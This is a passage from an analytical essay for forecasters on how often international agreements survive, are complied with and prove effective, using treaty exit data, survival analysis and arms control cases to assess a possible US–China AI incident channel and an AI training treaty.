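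The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). A value near zero means that the result is consistent with chance, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction means that chance alone would rarely produce it. The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed the comparisons to be made, including those by field, enforcement and number of parties. This makes it harder to pick comparisons that suit the results, as writing down reference classes in advance does for a forecast.

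Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, team members Poirier and Hoffman add that some treaties may have done harm. They associate the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they'll face few consequences. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with a fall in child labour.

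Outside trade and finance, the team tested four design features that negotiators could include: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, which meant measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing bodies, was associated with better results. Effects also looked larger when fewer countries had been involved in the negotiations, and when researchers measured them at signature rather than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may produce much of the effect by changing what governments regard as normal.

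The review has several limits that matter to a forecaster:

- A Z-statistic measures how clearly a study detects an effect, not how big the effect is. With four times as much data, the same effect gives a Z-statistic about twice as large. Trade economists often have records for thousands of pairs of countries over many years, while someone studying a security treaty may have a few dozen cases. Part of the difference between fields could come from this.

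- "No measurable effect" is not the same as no effect. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties in the weaker fields have either not worked or lacked studies rigorous enough to show that they did.

- Errors can also run the other way. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that a country's behaviour one year closely resembles its behaviour the year before, as does its list of treaties. Studies that ignore this may credit a treaty with an effect that isn't there.

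- The finding on enforcement is an association. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in agreements they already intend to keep, in which case adding sanctions to a treaty they dislike would do less than the figures suggest.

- The review covered only treaties with more than two parties. It therefore contains no agreement of the same form as the incident channel, or as any other arrangement between Washington and Beijing alone.

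Researchers also disagree about what effectiveness means. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research in one journal, finds that some authors ask whether an agreement solved the problem that prompted it, while others look at outputs, outcomes or some general idea of success. Raustiala prefers to ask only whether the rule produced an observable change in behaviour of the desired kind. A climate treaty might pass this test by cutting emissions noticeably below what they would have been, yet fail to solve the problem because the planet continued to warm.

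For these reasons, forecasters can't use any percentage from the review as the chance that a treaty will be effective. The review does justify scepticism about the third version of the question, and more so for a treaty with no penalties.

### Easy promises and difficult ones

The poor results on effectiveness seem to conflict with the usual view among international lawyers that states keep most of their agreements most of the time. Downs and colleagues suggested that both can be true because states mostly choose to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

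They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a neighbouring district that has kept its music budget. The players make equally few mistakes in both, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has missed that her own orchestras switched to easier music. Similarly, a high rate of treaty compliance may show only that governments avoid treaties they would struggle to keep.

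To allow for the difficulty of the music, Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their argument is that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. They set it out in a model of two countries, each of which starts with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both would gain from cutting tariffs together, but each would do even better in the short run by cheating while the other kept its tariffs low. The only deterrent is that the other country will then abandon the deal for a number of rounds. Cheating does not pay as long as

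G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Here G is the one-off gain from cheating, L is what the cheating country loses in each round without the treaty, T is the number of rounds the punishment lasts, and δ is the value a country puts on the next round relative to the present one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. At that level, two rounds of punishment outweigh a gain of up to about 1.85 times L, and a permanent breakdown outweighs one of up to 19 times L.

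G rises faster than L as the tariff cuts get deeper. In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs the threat of two rounds of punishment. Even the threat of a permanent breakdown cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Some historical cases support them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set ambitious limits on warships, and its members cheated on a large scale. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than announced, and the United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations. Between 1954 and 1978, oil tankers discharged between three and more than thirty times as much oil at sea as the law allowed. Compliance became almost perfect after a new agreement required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

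Downs and colleagues were arguing against what they called the managerial school, whose best-known members were the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. On the managerial view, states rarely break agreements on purpose. They fall short because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money or staff to carry it out, or because circumstances change in ways they can't control. The remedies are clearer rules, technical help, talks to settle disputes and, above all, openness about what each party is doing. Chayes and Chayes thought a high chance of discovery would deter cheating even without sanctions, because cheating brings little benefit if everyone knows about it. They also thought punishment could set off a cycle of retaliation that did more damage than the original offence.

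Part of this holds up well against the criticism. Downs and colleagues conceded that their argument would "fizzle" if situations that tempt states to cheat were much rarer than game theorists assume, and that it is hard to find out how common they are. They also accepted that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubted that the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing.

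The Hoffman review, published a quarter-century later, doesn't settle the dispute. Its result on enforcement and its failure to find any benefit from transparency both favour Downs and colleagues. But if treaties have most of their effect around the time of signing, as the review suggests, persuasion matters more than the tariff model implies.

The tanker case also supports both sides. Ports could punish violators effectively only because the new rule made violations easy to see. An inspector can check for the required tank but can't easily catch a ship pumping out oil at night.

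The two AI agreements are at opposite ends of this scale. The incident channel is shallow, so compliance rates for undemanding agreements are a reasonable starting point, but a good compliance record would be weak evidence that it had made anyone safer. A treaty limiting AI training would be deep if it held companies back from something they were about to do. Compliance rates from treaties that recorded existing plans would then be far too high for it. How the treaty was written would also matter, since a cap on the size of data centres would resemble the rule about tanks, while a ban on certain training methods inside them would resemble the rule about discharges.

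### Keeping the rates apart

A forecaster who averages a survival rate from a list of treaties, a compliance rate from wartime alliances and a pessimistic assessment of effectiveness into one estimate of how well agreements do will not get the probability of any outcome. For example, if 90 per cent of some class of agreements formally survive for five years and the parties comply with 50 per cent of those that survive, the average is 70 per cent, but no outcome occurs 70 per cent of the time.

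The two figures do combine in a different way. If the incident channel can work only while it formally exists, the chance that it is working in 2031 is

P(working) = P(survives) × P(working, given that it survives)

which with these invented figures is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. The second factor has to come from agreements that survived, and from promises about as demanding as this one. If staff might keep answering after a government had renounced the arrangement, as in the last row of the table of possible histories, the forecaster would add a small amount for that.

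Forecasters should average rates only when they measure the same outcome over the same period. Before combining any rates, they should write down the outcome each one measures, then convert or leave out any that measure something else. This often means reading how the researchers coded their cases, because a column headed "success" may include treaties that lapsed quietly, that a party was secretly violating, or that never constrained anyone.

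## How often states leave treaties

Formal survival is better documented than compliance or effectiveness, because governments register treaties with the United Nations and give notice when they leave. Published exit rates still range from under 1 per cent to 50 per cent, mostly because researchers count different things.

Suppose fifty states join a treaty and one leaves during the next ten years. This record yields four correct figures, depending on what is counted. One of the fifty ratifications (the formal acts by which states bind themselves to a treaty) has ended in exit, which is 2 per cent of ratifications. The only treaty in the sample has lost a member, so the share of treaties that have lost a member is 100 per cent. The members have spent about 500 years in the treaty between them, so the exit rate is 0.2 per cent per member-year. The treaty is still in force, so the share of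 treaties that have ended is zero.

### Exits from multilateral treaties

Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted the ratifications and withdrawals recorded from 1945 to 2010 in the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register of treaties. He found 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties and 1,430 withdrawals, or 1.9 per cent of ratifications. Some states leave together by arrangement, as the members of the Warsaw Pact did when they dissolved it in 1991. Unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while the others remain bound, numbered 572, or 0.8 per cent of ratifications.

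Helfer's earlier count, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), gives a much higher rate of 4.8 per cent, based on 1,547 exits and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004. His period is six years shorter than Schmidt's, yet he has more exits and fewer than half as many ratifications, so the two databases must differ in what they include. Helfer used the archives of other organisations as well as the UN's, and included exits from treaties dating back to 1900. Some of those exits may have no matching ratification in his figures, which start in 1945. Quoting either percentage to a decimal place is misleading without its definition.

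Helfer counted treaties instead of ratifications and found that 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5 per cent) had lost at least one member. Because there were many exits from few treaties, he inferred that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their members, who then leave in groups. Schmidt's figures also suggest clustering, since 350 of his 572 unilateral exits came after another state had already left the treaty.

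One state's exit may also make others more likely to follow. Schmidt cites this finding from the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, who study withdrawal from international organisations. In Helfer's explanation, by contrast, all the members have the same complaint. Either way, the exits, like the closely related alliance failures, are not independent pieces of evidence.

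Helfer's figures also give a rough annual exit rate. In ten of the twelve five-year periods he examined, exits came to between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent of all ratifications registered since 1945, or about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent a year. At that rate, a state that joins a multilateral treaty has about a 99 per cent chance of still belonging five years later.

### Treaties that are still young

The 3.5 per cent figure covers both old and new treaties. Of the 265 treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 37 (14 per cent) had lost a member by the end of 2004. Treaties concluded in the last five years of Helfer's period had little time to lose members, so including them lowers the average.

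If an agreement is still in force when the data end, its total duration is unknown. Statisticians call this problem censoring. Excluding the agreement would discard the evidence from the years it has already survived.

The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which uses each agreement for as long as researchers could observe it. Suppose a class contains ten agreements. One ends during its first year. Three more are only two years old when the data stop. Of the remaining six, one ends in its fourth year and five reach their fifth anniversary. The calculation multiplies the survival rates at each ending, using only the agreements still under observation at that point:

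S(5) = (1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/6) = 0.9 × 0.833 = 0.75

Counting the three young agreements as successes would have given 80 per cent, and leaving them out would have given five out of seven, or 71 per cent. The method assumes that the young agreements face the same risks as the older ones did at the same age. That assumption is weakest when politics has changed since, and all the counts described here end before the prominent American withdrawals of the late 2010s.

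### Converting a rate from one period to another

Researchers rarely report survival over exactly the period a forecaster needs. To convert one period into another, forecasters use the hazard rate, the probability that an agreement still in being ends within the next short period, usually stated per year. If the hazard, written λ, stays the same throughout an agreement's life, the chance that the agreement survives for t years is

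S(t) = exp(−λt)

Suppose half of the agreements in some class end within thirty years. Then 0.5 = exp(−30λ), so λ = 0.693 ÷ 30 = 0.0231, or about 2.3 per cent a year. The share that lasts at least five years is S(5) = exp(−5 × 0.0231) = exp(−0.1155) ≈ 0.89.

The annual hazard is higher than the 1.7 per cent given by dividing 50 by 30, because each year's endings come only from the agreements that are left. A hazard of 1.7 per cent would end only about 40 per cent of them in thirty years.

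The formula assumes a constant hazard of exit, but treaties often violate this assumption. Helfer found that some treaties forbid members to leave until a set number of years has passed, while others allow exit only at fixed intervals. The hazard of lawful exit from these treaties is zero for a while and then jumps. For a treaty with a ten-year lock-in, the formula would predict some exits in the first five years, although the treaty permits none. Other agreements are most likely to fail early, before officials have built routines around them, and for these the formula overstates five-year survival.

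### How long American agreements last

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko applied survival analysis to 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's annual list of international agreements that the department considers in force.

Nyarko compared two legal forms of agreement that are equally binding on the United States in international law. In American law, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement doesn't, and the president usually concludes one under authority that Congress has already granted by ordinary legislation. Only 5 per cent of the agreements were treaties, but they lasted longer than the rest, even after Nyarko controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and the president's strength in the Senate.

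The working paper puts the chance of ending within the period, which is about thirty years, at 15 per cent for a typical treaty and 50 per cent for a typical executive agreement. The second figure would give exactly the five-year survival rate worked out above, 89 per cent. But both figures appear to be mislabelled. Nyarko describes them as probabilities, and they come from his estimates of cumulative hazard, which is the total of the hazards over the whole period. A cumulative hazard is not a probability and can even exceed 1. The probability of having ended is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard:

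- For executive agreements, 1 − exp(−0.5) = 0.39.
- For treaties, 1 − exp(−0.15) = 0.14.

The same passage contains the figures 0.4 and 0.14, which Nyarko describes as the chance that an agreement will end at the close of the period if it has lasted until then. They match the converted values so closely that they are almost certainly the chances of ending at some point within the thirty years. If so, the hazard for a typical executive agreement is 0.5 ÷ 30, or 1.7 per cent a year, and five-year survival is 92 per cent instead of 89. For a treaty, five-year survival is about 98 per cent.

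The "typical" agreement in Nyarko's curves is a modelled defence agreement with Mexico, signed under Ronald Reagan, because those were the most common values in the data. Only 1 per cent of defence agreements were treaties, compared with 94 per cent of extradition agreements. The model assumes that the treaty form lowers the hazard by the same proportion, about 70 per cent, whatever the subject. The graph's estimate of how long a defence treaty lasts therefore depends largely on what happened to treaties on other subjects, such as extradition and tax.

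A cruder estimate doesn't use the model. The 7,966 agreements were in force for an average of 15.26 years, or about 121,600 agreement-years in total. About 20 per cent of the agreements, or roughly 1,600, ended. Dividing endings by agreement-years gives a hazard of 1.3 per cent a year and five-year survival of 94 per cent.

This estimate is probably a little high, because endings came disproportionately early. The agreements that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average, whereas a constant hazard would have produced an average of roughly ten, given how long the agreements had been on the list. If half of the endings came within the first five years, five-year survival would be nearer 90 per cent.

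### The reply to Nyarko

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had left out the most important influence on how long an agreement lasts, its intended duration. In her random sample of 234 agreements from the UN Treaty Series, more than half were finite by design. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a limited term.

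Between 1957 and 1967, for instance, the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements for the sale of surplus American farm produce. The goods and quantities changed each time, and both sides gained from being able to adjust them. Counting each agreement separately gives three endings in about a decade, even though the cooperation continued throughout. Koremenos compared such endings to a patient no longer going to hospital because a broken limb has healed. She thought the omission serious enough to cast doubt on Nyarko's conclusions.

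Her objection weakens the claim that executive agreements are less reliable, but Nyarko's figures are still reasonable estimates of how often an American agreement drops off the State Department's list, for whatever reason. They would overstate how often governments break off cooperation if many agreements simply expired or were replaced by new ones.

Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, pointed out that the list doesn't show why an agreement disappeared. The United States or the other party may have withdrawn, the agreement may have expired, or the two sides may have replaced it with a newer one. In defence, Nyarko argued that an expiry date can reflect doubts about whether a party will keep its word. Swaine accepted the possibility but saw no way to tell how often this happened, or which party the doubts concerned.

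He also doubted that the treaty form makes agreements last. Presidents and senators may insist on it for agreements they already expect to matter for a long time. If so, that selection would explain why treaties last, and sending a fragile AI agreement to the Senate would do little to strengthen it.

### What a count of exits leaves out

Some recorded exits accompany a move to deeper cooperation, and others are later reversed. When governments created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined the WTO. According to Helfer, they did this to push developing countries into accepting a broader package of obligations. An exit count would include these withdrawals even though trade cooperation had deepened. The United States also left the International Labour Organization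 and the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, over disagreements about how they were run, and later rejoined both. The Soviet Union and its allies did the same with the World Health Organization in the 1950s.

Undercounting is harder to detect, because there is no notice to find. Schmidt warns that the UN register is more likely to include withdrawals that follow the rules. The timing of 220 of his 222 initial exits fitted the treaty's withdrawal clause. The figures omit states that stop complying without telling anyone and states that only suspend their participation, as Russia did for years with the European conventional forces treaty.

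Security treaties look stable in Schmidt's register. They make up 244 of its 2,579 treaties but only nine of the 222 initial exits, while economic treaties make up 1,049 of the treaties and 121 of the exits. Governments may be more reluctant to leave security treaties, or they may prefer to evade them quietly, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. The register doesn't show which explanation is right.

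Inactive agreements cause a similar problem. Swaine calls them "zombie pacts", which the State Department still lists although they no longer matter to anyone. The political scientist Julia Gray uses the same image for international organisations that appear active but make no progress on their mandates. She and Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni are among the scholars who study how international organisations decline or die. Membership records cover this badly, because an organisation whose members stop attending but never resign will have no recorded exits.

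### Which rates fit a two-party arrangement

The table converts the main figures to five years, assuming a steady hazard.

| What survives | Source | Hazard per year | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state's membership of a multilateral treaty | Helfer | 0.1–0.3% | about 99% |
| The full membership of a treaty concluded in 1945–49 | Helfer | about 0.3% | about 99% |
| Any listed US agreement | Nyarko | 1.3% | 94%, or nearer 90% if endings come early |
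| A typical executive agreement | Nyarko, corrected | 1.7% | 92% |
| A typical Senate-approved treaty | Nyarko, corrected | 0.5% | 98% |

The percentages of ratifications do not apply directly to the incident channel, because they describe single members leaving large treaties, most of which continue afterwards, whereas either government can end the channel alone. Doubling the annual rate per member allows for two possible leavers and gives a five-year survival rate of 97 to 99 per cent. But this assumes that Washington and Beijing would treat their private arrangement as they treat a treaty with dozens of members. Schmidt and Helfer left out bilateral treaties, partly because the records of who ended them are poor. Helfer mentions that the UN's figures for bilateral withdrawals are much higher, but he gives no rate, and a larger number of bilateral treaties could account for some or all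 of the difference.

Nyarko's executive agreements are the closest match. About 94 per cent of the agreements on his list were bilateral, the United States was a party to all of them, and few needed Senate approval. About 90 per cent is therefore a fair starting point for the first version of the running question, on formal survival. The main difference is that his agreements were legally binding and had an official entry that someone could delete. Schmidt excluded informal agreements because decisions to join and leave them are "neither well-defined nor observable to external actors". Because an informal channel can lapse without anyone formally ending it, its formal survival rate may well be higher than 90 per cent but less useful to a forecaster.

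Leaving a treaty also does diplomatic damage that abandoning an informal channel may avoid. Schmidt estimates that in the seven years after a unilateral exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the departing state than comparable non-members did. If this discourages governments from leaving treaties, treaty exit rates will understate how readily they abandon arrangements that are not based on a treaty.

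For the second version, on whether the channel works, these datasets give only the first factor in the calculation, the chance that the arrangement survives.

A broad treaty on AI training would more closely resemble the treaties in the UN register, so 99 per cent would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that a given ordinary member would still belong after five years. It would be a poor estimate of the chance that the treaty itself would last, because the register counts every member equally. A limit on frontier training could survive the loss of a country with no large data centres, but probably not the loss of the United States or China.

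## Arms control on fast-changing and dual-use technologies

Most treaties in the UN register have nothing to do with weapons, and few concern a technology that their members were racing to improve. AI is such a technology, and it is also dual-use, meaning that the same hardware and software serve civilian and military purposes. A closer reference class for a treaty on AI training would contain agreements on military technologies that were changing quickly or had large civilian uses. Researchers have seldom recorded how long such agreements lasted, and have more often asked whether they restrained anyone.

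### What the datasets cover

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University maintains a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. The centre released it in June 2024 and a larger version a year later, according to its page *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. An article introducing the database is still under review.

In April 2026 the centre held a two-day online research sprint in which about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students searched the data for lessons about AI. Several teams then published short posts. These are quick first analyses, so forecasters should treat their figures as provisional.

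Wan, Tefera and colleagues found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 per cent of the agreements they studied have no oversight. Oversight in the rest ranges from a duty to consult, through self-reporting, to independent verification. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They use "independent" loosely, since their examples include the first US–Soviet limits on strategic weapons, which each side checked with its own satellites.

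Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate.

*Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examines why states sign treaties and then fail to ratify them. The team found no statistically significant link between failure to ratify and how intrusive the verification is, whether the treaty has procedures for disputes, or whether it is bilateral. They suspect that domestic politics matters more, but they couldn't test this with their data. By their count, 25 per cent of the Arms Trade Treaty's signatories had not ratified it. The newer UN figures in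 their closing note would make it about 17 per cent.

None of these teams calculated how long agreements last. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page charts the cumulative number of treaty withdrawals over time, but not the treaties' survival rate.

Budlong's (2021) master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, found that agreements lasted longest when at least one member had nuclear weapons. Agreements without verification also tended to last longer. Governments may leave out inspections when a limit is easy to check from a distance or when they have little interest in breaking it, so this result doesn't mean that inspections shorten treaties. Budlong also reports the political scientist Sarah Kreps's finding that an arms control agreement is more likely to become binding if it builds on an earlier one.

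Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) has the most useful coding for a forecaster. It lists 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian laws on poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and rates the success of nearly all of them. An attempt counts as successful if states showed restraint in developing, producing, deploying or using the weapon. This definition mixes compliance with effectiveness and has little to do with whether the agreement formally survived.

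### Four restrictions and their outcomes

In 1899, governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop projectiles from balloons for five years. In 1907, four years after the first aeroplane flight, they renewed the lapsed ban and also prohibited the bombardment "by whatever means" of undefended towns. In the first weeks of the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing each other's cities. Scharre and Lamberth classify the balloon ban as short-lived and the rule on undefended towns as a failure. The delegates had foreseen that aircraft would be dangerous, but not how hard it would be to defend a city against them.

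The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restrained its members for longer. Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France fixed the relative sizes of their fleets of large warships at 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, mainly to avoid a ruinous building race. They left out cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and agreed on those only in 1930, after failing in 1927. Japan resented its smaller share and announced in 1935 that it would let the treaty expire. The limits lasted 14 years, but Scharre and Lamberth call them "short lived", as they do the balloon ban.

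The first international ban on chemical weapons failed badly, but later ones worked better. The 1899 declaration covered only gas fired in projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released 170 tons of chlorine by opening canisters by hand, which Germany argued was legal. A broader protocol followed in 1925, and the major powers largely kept gas off the battlefield in the Second World War, although they all had stocks of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, also banned development, production and stockpiling.

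The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best precedent for inspecting a civilian industry. Its inspectors can visit any member state, and a member cannot refuse a challenge inspection, which another member can request at short notice. By 2022 they had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of declared stockpiles. But Syria used chemical weapons before and after it joined. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, record that it also failed to comply with inspections and lost some of its membership rights. According to the inspection study by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator.

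The ban on blinding lasers is the clearest success. In the early 1990s, lasers that could permanently blind soldiers seemed close to practical use, and governments banned them in 1995, before any army had adopted them. Many armies could build such a laser, but none had fielded one when Scharre and Lamberth wrote. Armies gave up little, because the ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind permanently. They may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and have much the same effect in battle.

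Scharre and Lamberth conclude that simple prohibitions hold up better than rules allowing a weapon only in some circumstances. "No gas" is clear to both sides in the middle of a war, but "bomb only military targets" was not, because bombers in the 1940s couldn't hit them reliably. They think a ban on a new technology stands a better chance if it describes the weapon's purpose instead of technical details that may change. A treaty that defined frontier AI by the computing power used in training could go wrong in the way the 1899 gas declaration did, because the definition might be accurate at signing but miss the most dangerous systems a few years later. "No AI" would be no better, and Scharre and Lamberth compare it to governments in the late nineteenth century agreeing to "no industrialization".

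### Inspection reveals more than cheating

If arms races waste money, rivals should be able to save it by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they seldom do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Two rivals would both be better off if they reached the same political settlement without paying for weapons.
2. Each worries that the other will cheat in secret.
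3. Monitoring could remove that worry, because a country can prove it is not arming by giving its rival enough access.
4. The access also reveals other things. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it.
5. A deal must therefore meet two conditions at once. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring side can exploit it.
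6. For some weapons no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and the rivals go on arming even though both know it is wasteful.

They put this into a model in which one country might arm and the other watches. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if

δ × [p + q(1 − p)] × V ≥ δpG − k

Here k is the cost of one secret attempt to arm, p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is what the cheat gains by becoming armed. V is the total value that the deal saves the two sides, which the monitoring side can offer as a reward and withdraw if it discovers cheating. q is the chance that the monitoring side detects a failed attempt using only its own spies and satellites, and δ is again the value of the next round relative to this one. The left-hand side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating.

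Suppose that δ is 0.95, p is 0.1, G is 8, k is 0.1 and V is 1.5. Cheating is then worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.1 = 0.66. The expected loss from cheating is 0.14 + 1.28q, so q must be at least about 0.41 for the deal to hold. If spies and satellites would catch only one attempt in five (q = 0.2), the country has to admit inspectors for the deal to hold, and it may refuse if they would learn too much.

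Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had anything to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept general limits without them. In the Cold War, most US–Soviet agreements covered only weapons each side could monitor for itself.

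The naval treaty fits the theory because spies could watch large warships under construction, so it needed no inspectors. This is a better explanation of why governments signed the treaty than of how well they complied with it. Downs and colleagues found that the United States missed most of the Japanese violations. Spies could presumably count ships more easily than they could estimate their tonnage.

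Better monitoring technology may not ease the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI could collect more information about compliance, but that the same information can give the side that collects it a military advantage. A new tool helps only if it can confirm compliance without revealing much else. A device that reported only a data centre's power use would come closer to this than an inspector with access to the servers.

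### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to dual-use technologies. Almost every technology has civilian uses, so they look at two features that vary between technologies.

Two features of a dual-use technology affect how hard an arms control agreement is to verify. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect a violation. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy both rely on the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who checks one item also sees much that is unrelated to the agreement, so access does more damage. Poor distinguishability and high integration can each be manageable without the other.

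| Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Is the technology widely integrated? | Example | Prospects for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Missile silos | Good, since distant monitoring is enough |
| Yes | Yes | Battleships | Fair, if the parties can check from outside the shipyard |
| No | No | Uranium enrichment plants | Fair, since inspectors need close access, but only to a few specialised sites |
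| No | Yes | AI training | Poor, since inspectors need close access to sites that matter for much else |

According to the inspection study by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors looking for sarin only have to check whether it is present, but at a data centre they would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and would probably see commercial secrets in the process. According to the same study, the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work because the weapons have barely changed. AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

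Negotiators could try to make AI easier to inspect by regulating advanced chips or a site's power supply. Counting chips or measuring power requires less access than examining software, but both are only loosely connected to the danger.

### One coding, several rates

The table by Scharre and Lamberth allows a rough calculation. Of its 44 rows, 33 remain after excluding seven that predate 1868, when modern weapons treaties began, three that describe restraint without any agreement, and one that covers attempted submarine bans that never took effect.

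A forecaster interested in AI would want only some of these. One possible rule admits restrictions on a technology that was new at the time or came from a largely civilian industry, and excludes those that merely keep weapons out of a place, such as Antarctica or space. By this rule 17 rows qualify:

- from before 1945, the rows on exploding bullets, expanding bullets, gas projectiles, balloons, the bombing of undefended towns, submarine warfare, navies, and the 1925 protocol on chemical and bacteriological weapons;
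- from after 1945, the rows on the spread of nuclear weapons, missile defences, biological weapons, environmental warfare, the Chemical Weapons Convention, blinding lasers, and three sets of export controls.

The success rate depends heavily on which verdicts count as success.

| Verdicts counted as success | All 33 | The 17 on new or dual-use technologies |
|---|---|---|
| "Successful", without serious qualification | 11 (33%) | 3 (18%) |
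| Also "generally" or "largely" successful | 20 (61%) | 8 (47%) |
| Also mixed or partial success | 24 (73%) | 11 (65%) |
| Also restrictions that worked for a time and then ended | 29 (88%) | 14 (82%) |

The second row is probably the fairest reading of the verdicts. On that reading, 47 per cent of the 17 restrictions on new and dual-use technologies succeeded, compared with 12 of the other 16 (75 per cent). The samples are small, so the difference could be chance. Wilson's method gives a plausible range of 26 to 69 per cent for the new and dual-use technologies and 51 to 90 per cent for the others. The rule for admitting cases also matters. Readmitting the two rows on space, on the ground that rockets also launch satellites, raises the success rate for new and dual-use technologies to 53 per cent.

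The verdicts also cover each restriction's whole life, whereas the forecast question covers five years. The naval limits lasted 14 years and the treaty on missile defences lasted 30. The 1899 gas declaration was not tested until the First World War, 15 years after it was signed, when it failed. If these three count as successes at five years, the figure rises from 8 to 11 out of 17, or 65 per cent. Stricter scoring on compliance would lower the figure, since the table lists the ban on biological weapons as generally successful despite the Soviet programme.

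The rows also aren't equal units. One row combines five US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear agreements, including SALT II, which never entered into force, while the Outer Space Treaty supplies two rows. Chemical weapons appear in several rows, and later bans built on earlier ones, so their successes aren't independent.

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) lists 29 agreements with their current status, and ten (34 per cent) are still in force. Most of those ten settle the status of a particular territory, such as the Åland Islands or Cyprus. None of the five treaties on warships or missiles is still in force. Current status is a harsh test because the Washington limits count the same as an agreement that collapsed within a year.

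### Agreements that nobody signed

All these rates cover only agreements that governments reached. Russia proposed a ban on submarines in 1899, and the other delegates voted it down. Britain proposed one in 1921–22, and France was among the countries that refused. Negotiators drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them, and 31 countries failed to agree on general arms limits at Geneva in 1932. Lists of treaties rarely include failed talks and almost never include ideas that diplomats dropped before any conference.

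Suppose that governments seriously discuss ten restrictions, sign four, and keep three. The success rate among signed agreements is 75 per cent, but only 30 per cent of the proposals succeeded. A forecaster who wants to know whether the hypothetical treaty on AI training will be restraining anyone in 2031 needs both steps:

P(working) = P(signed) × P(working, given that it is signed)

The 47 or 65 per cent applies only to the second factor. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the first factor is low for any technology that rivals can't check without exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe give reasons to expect AI training to be among the hardest cases.

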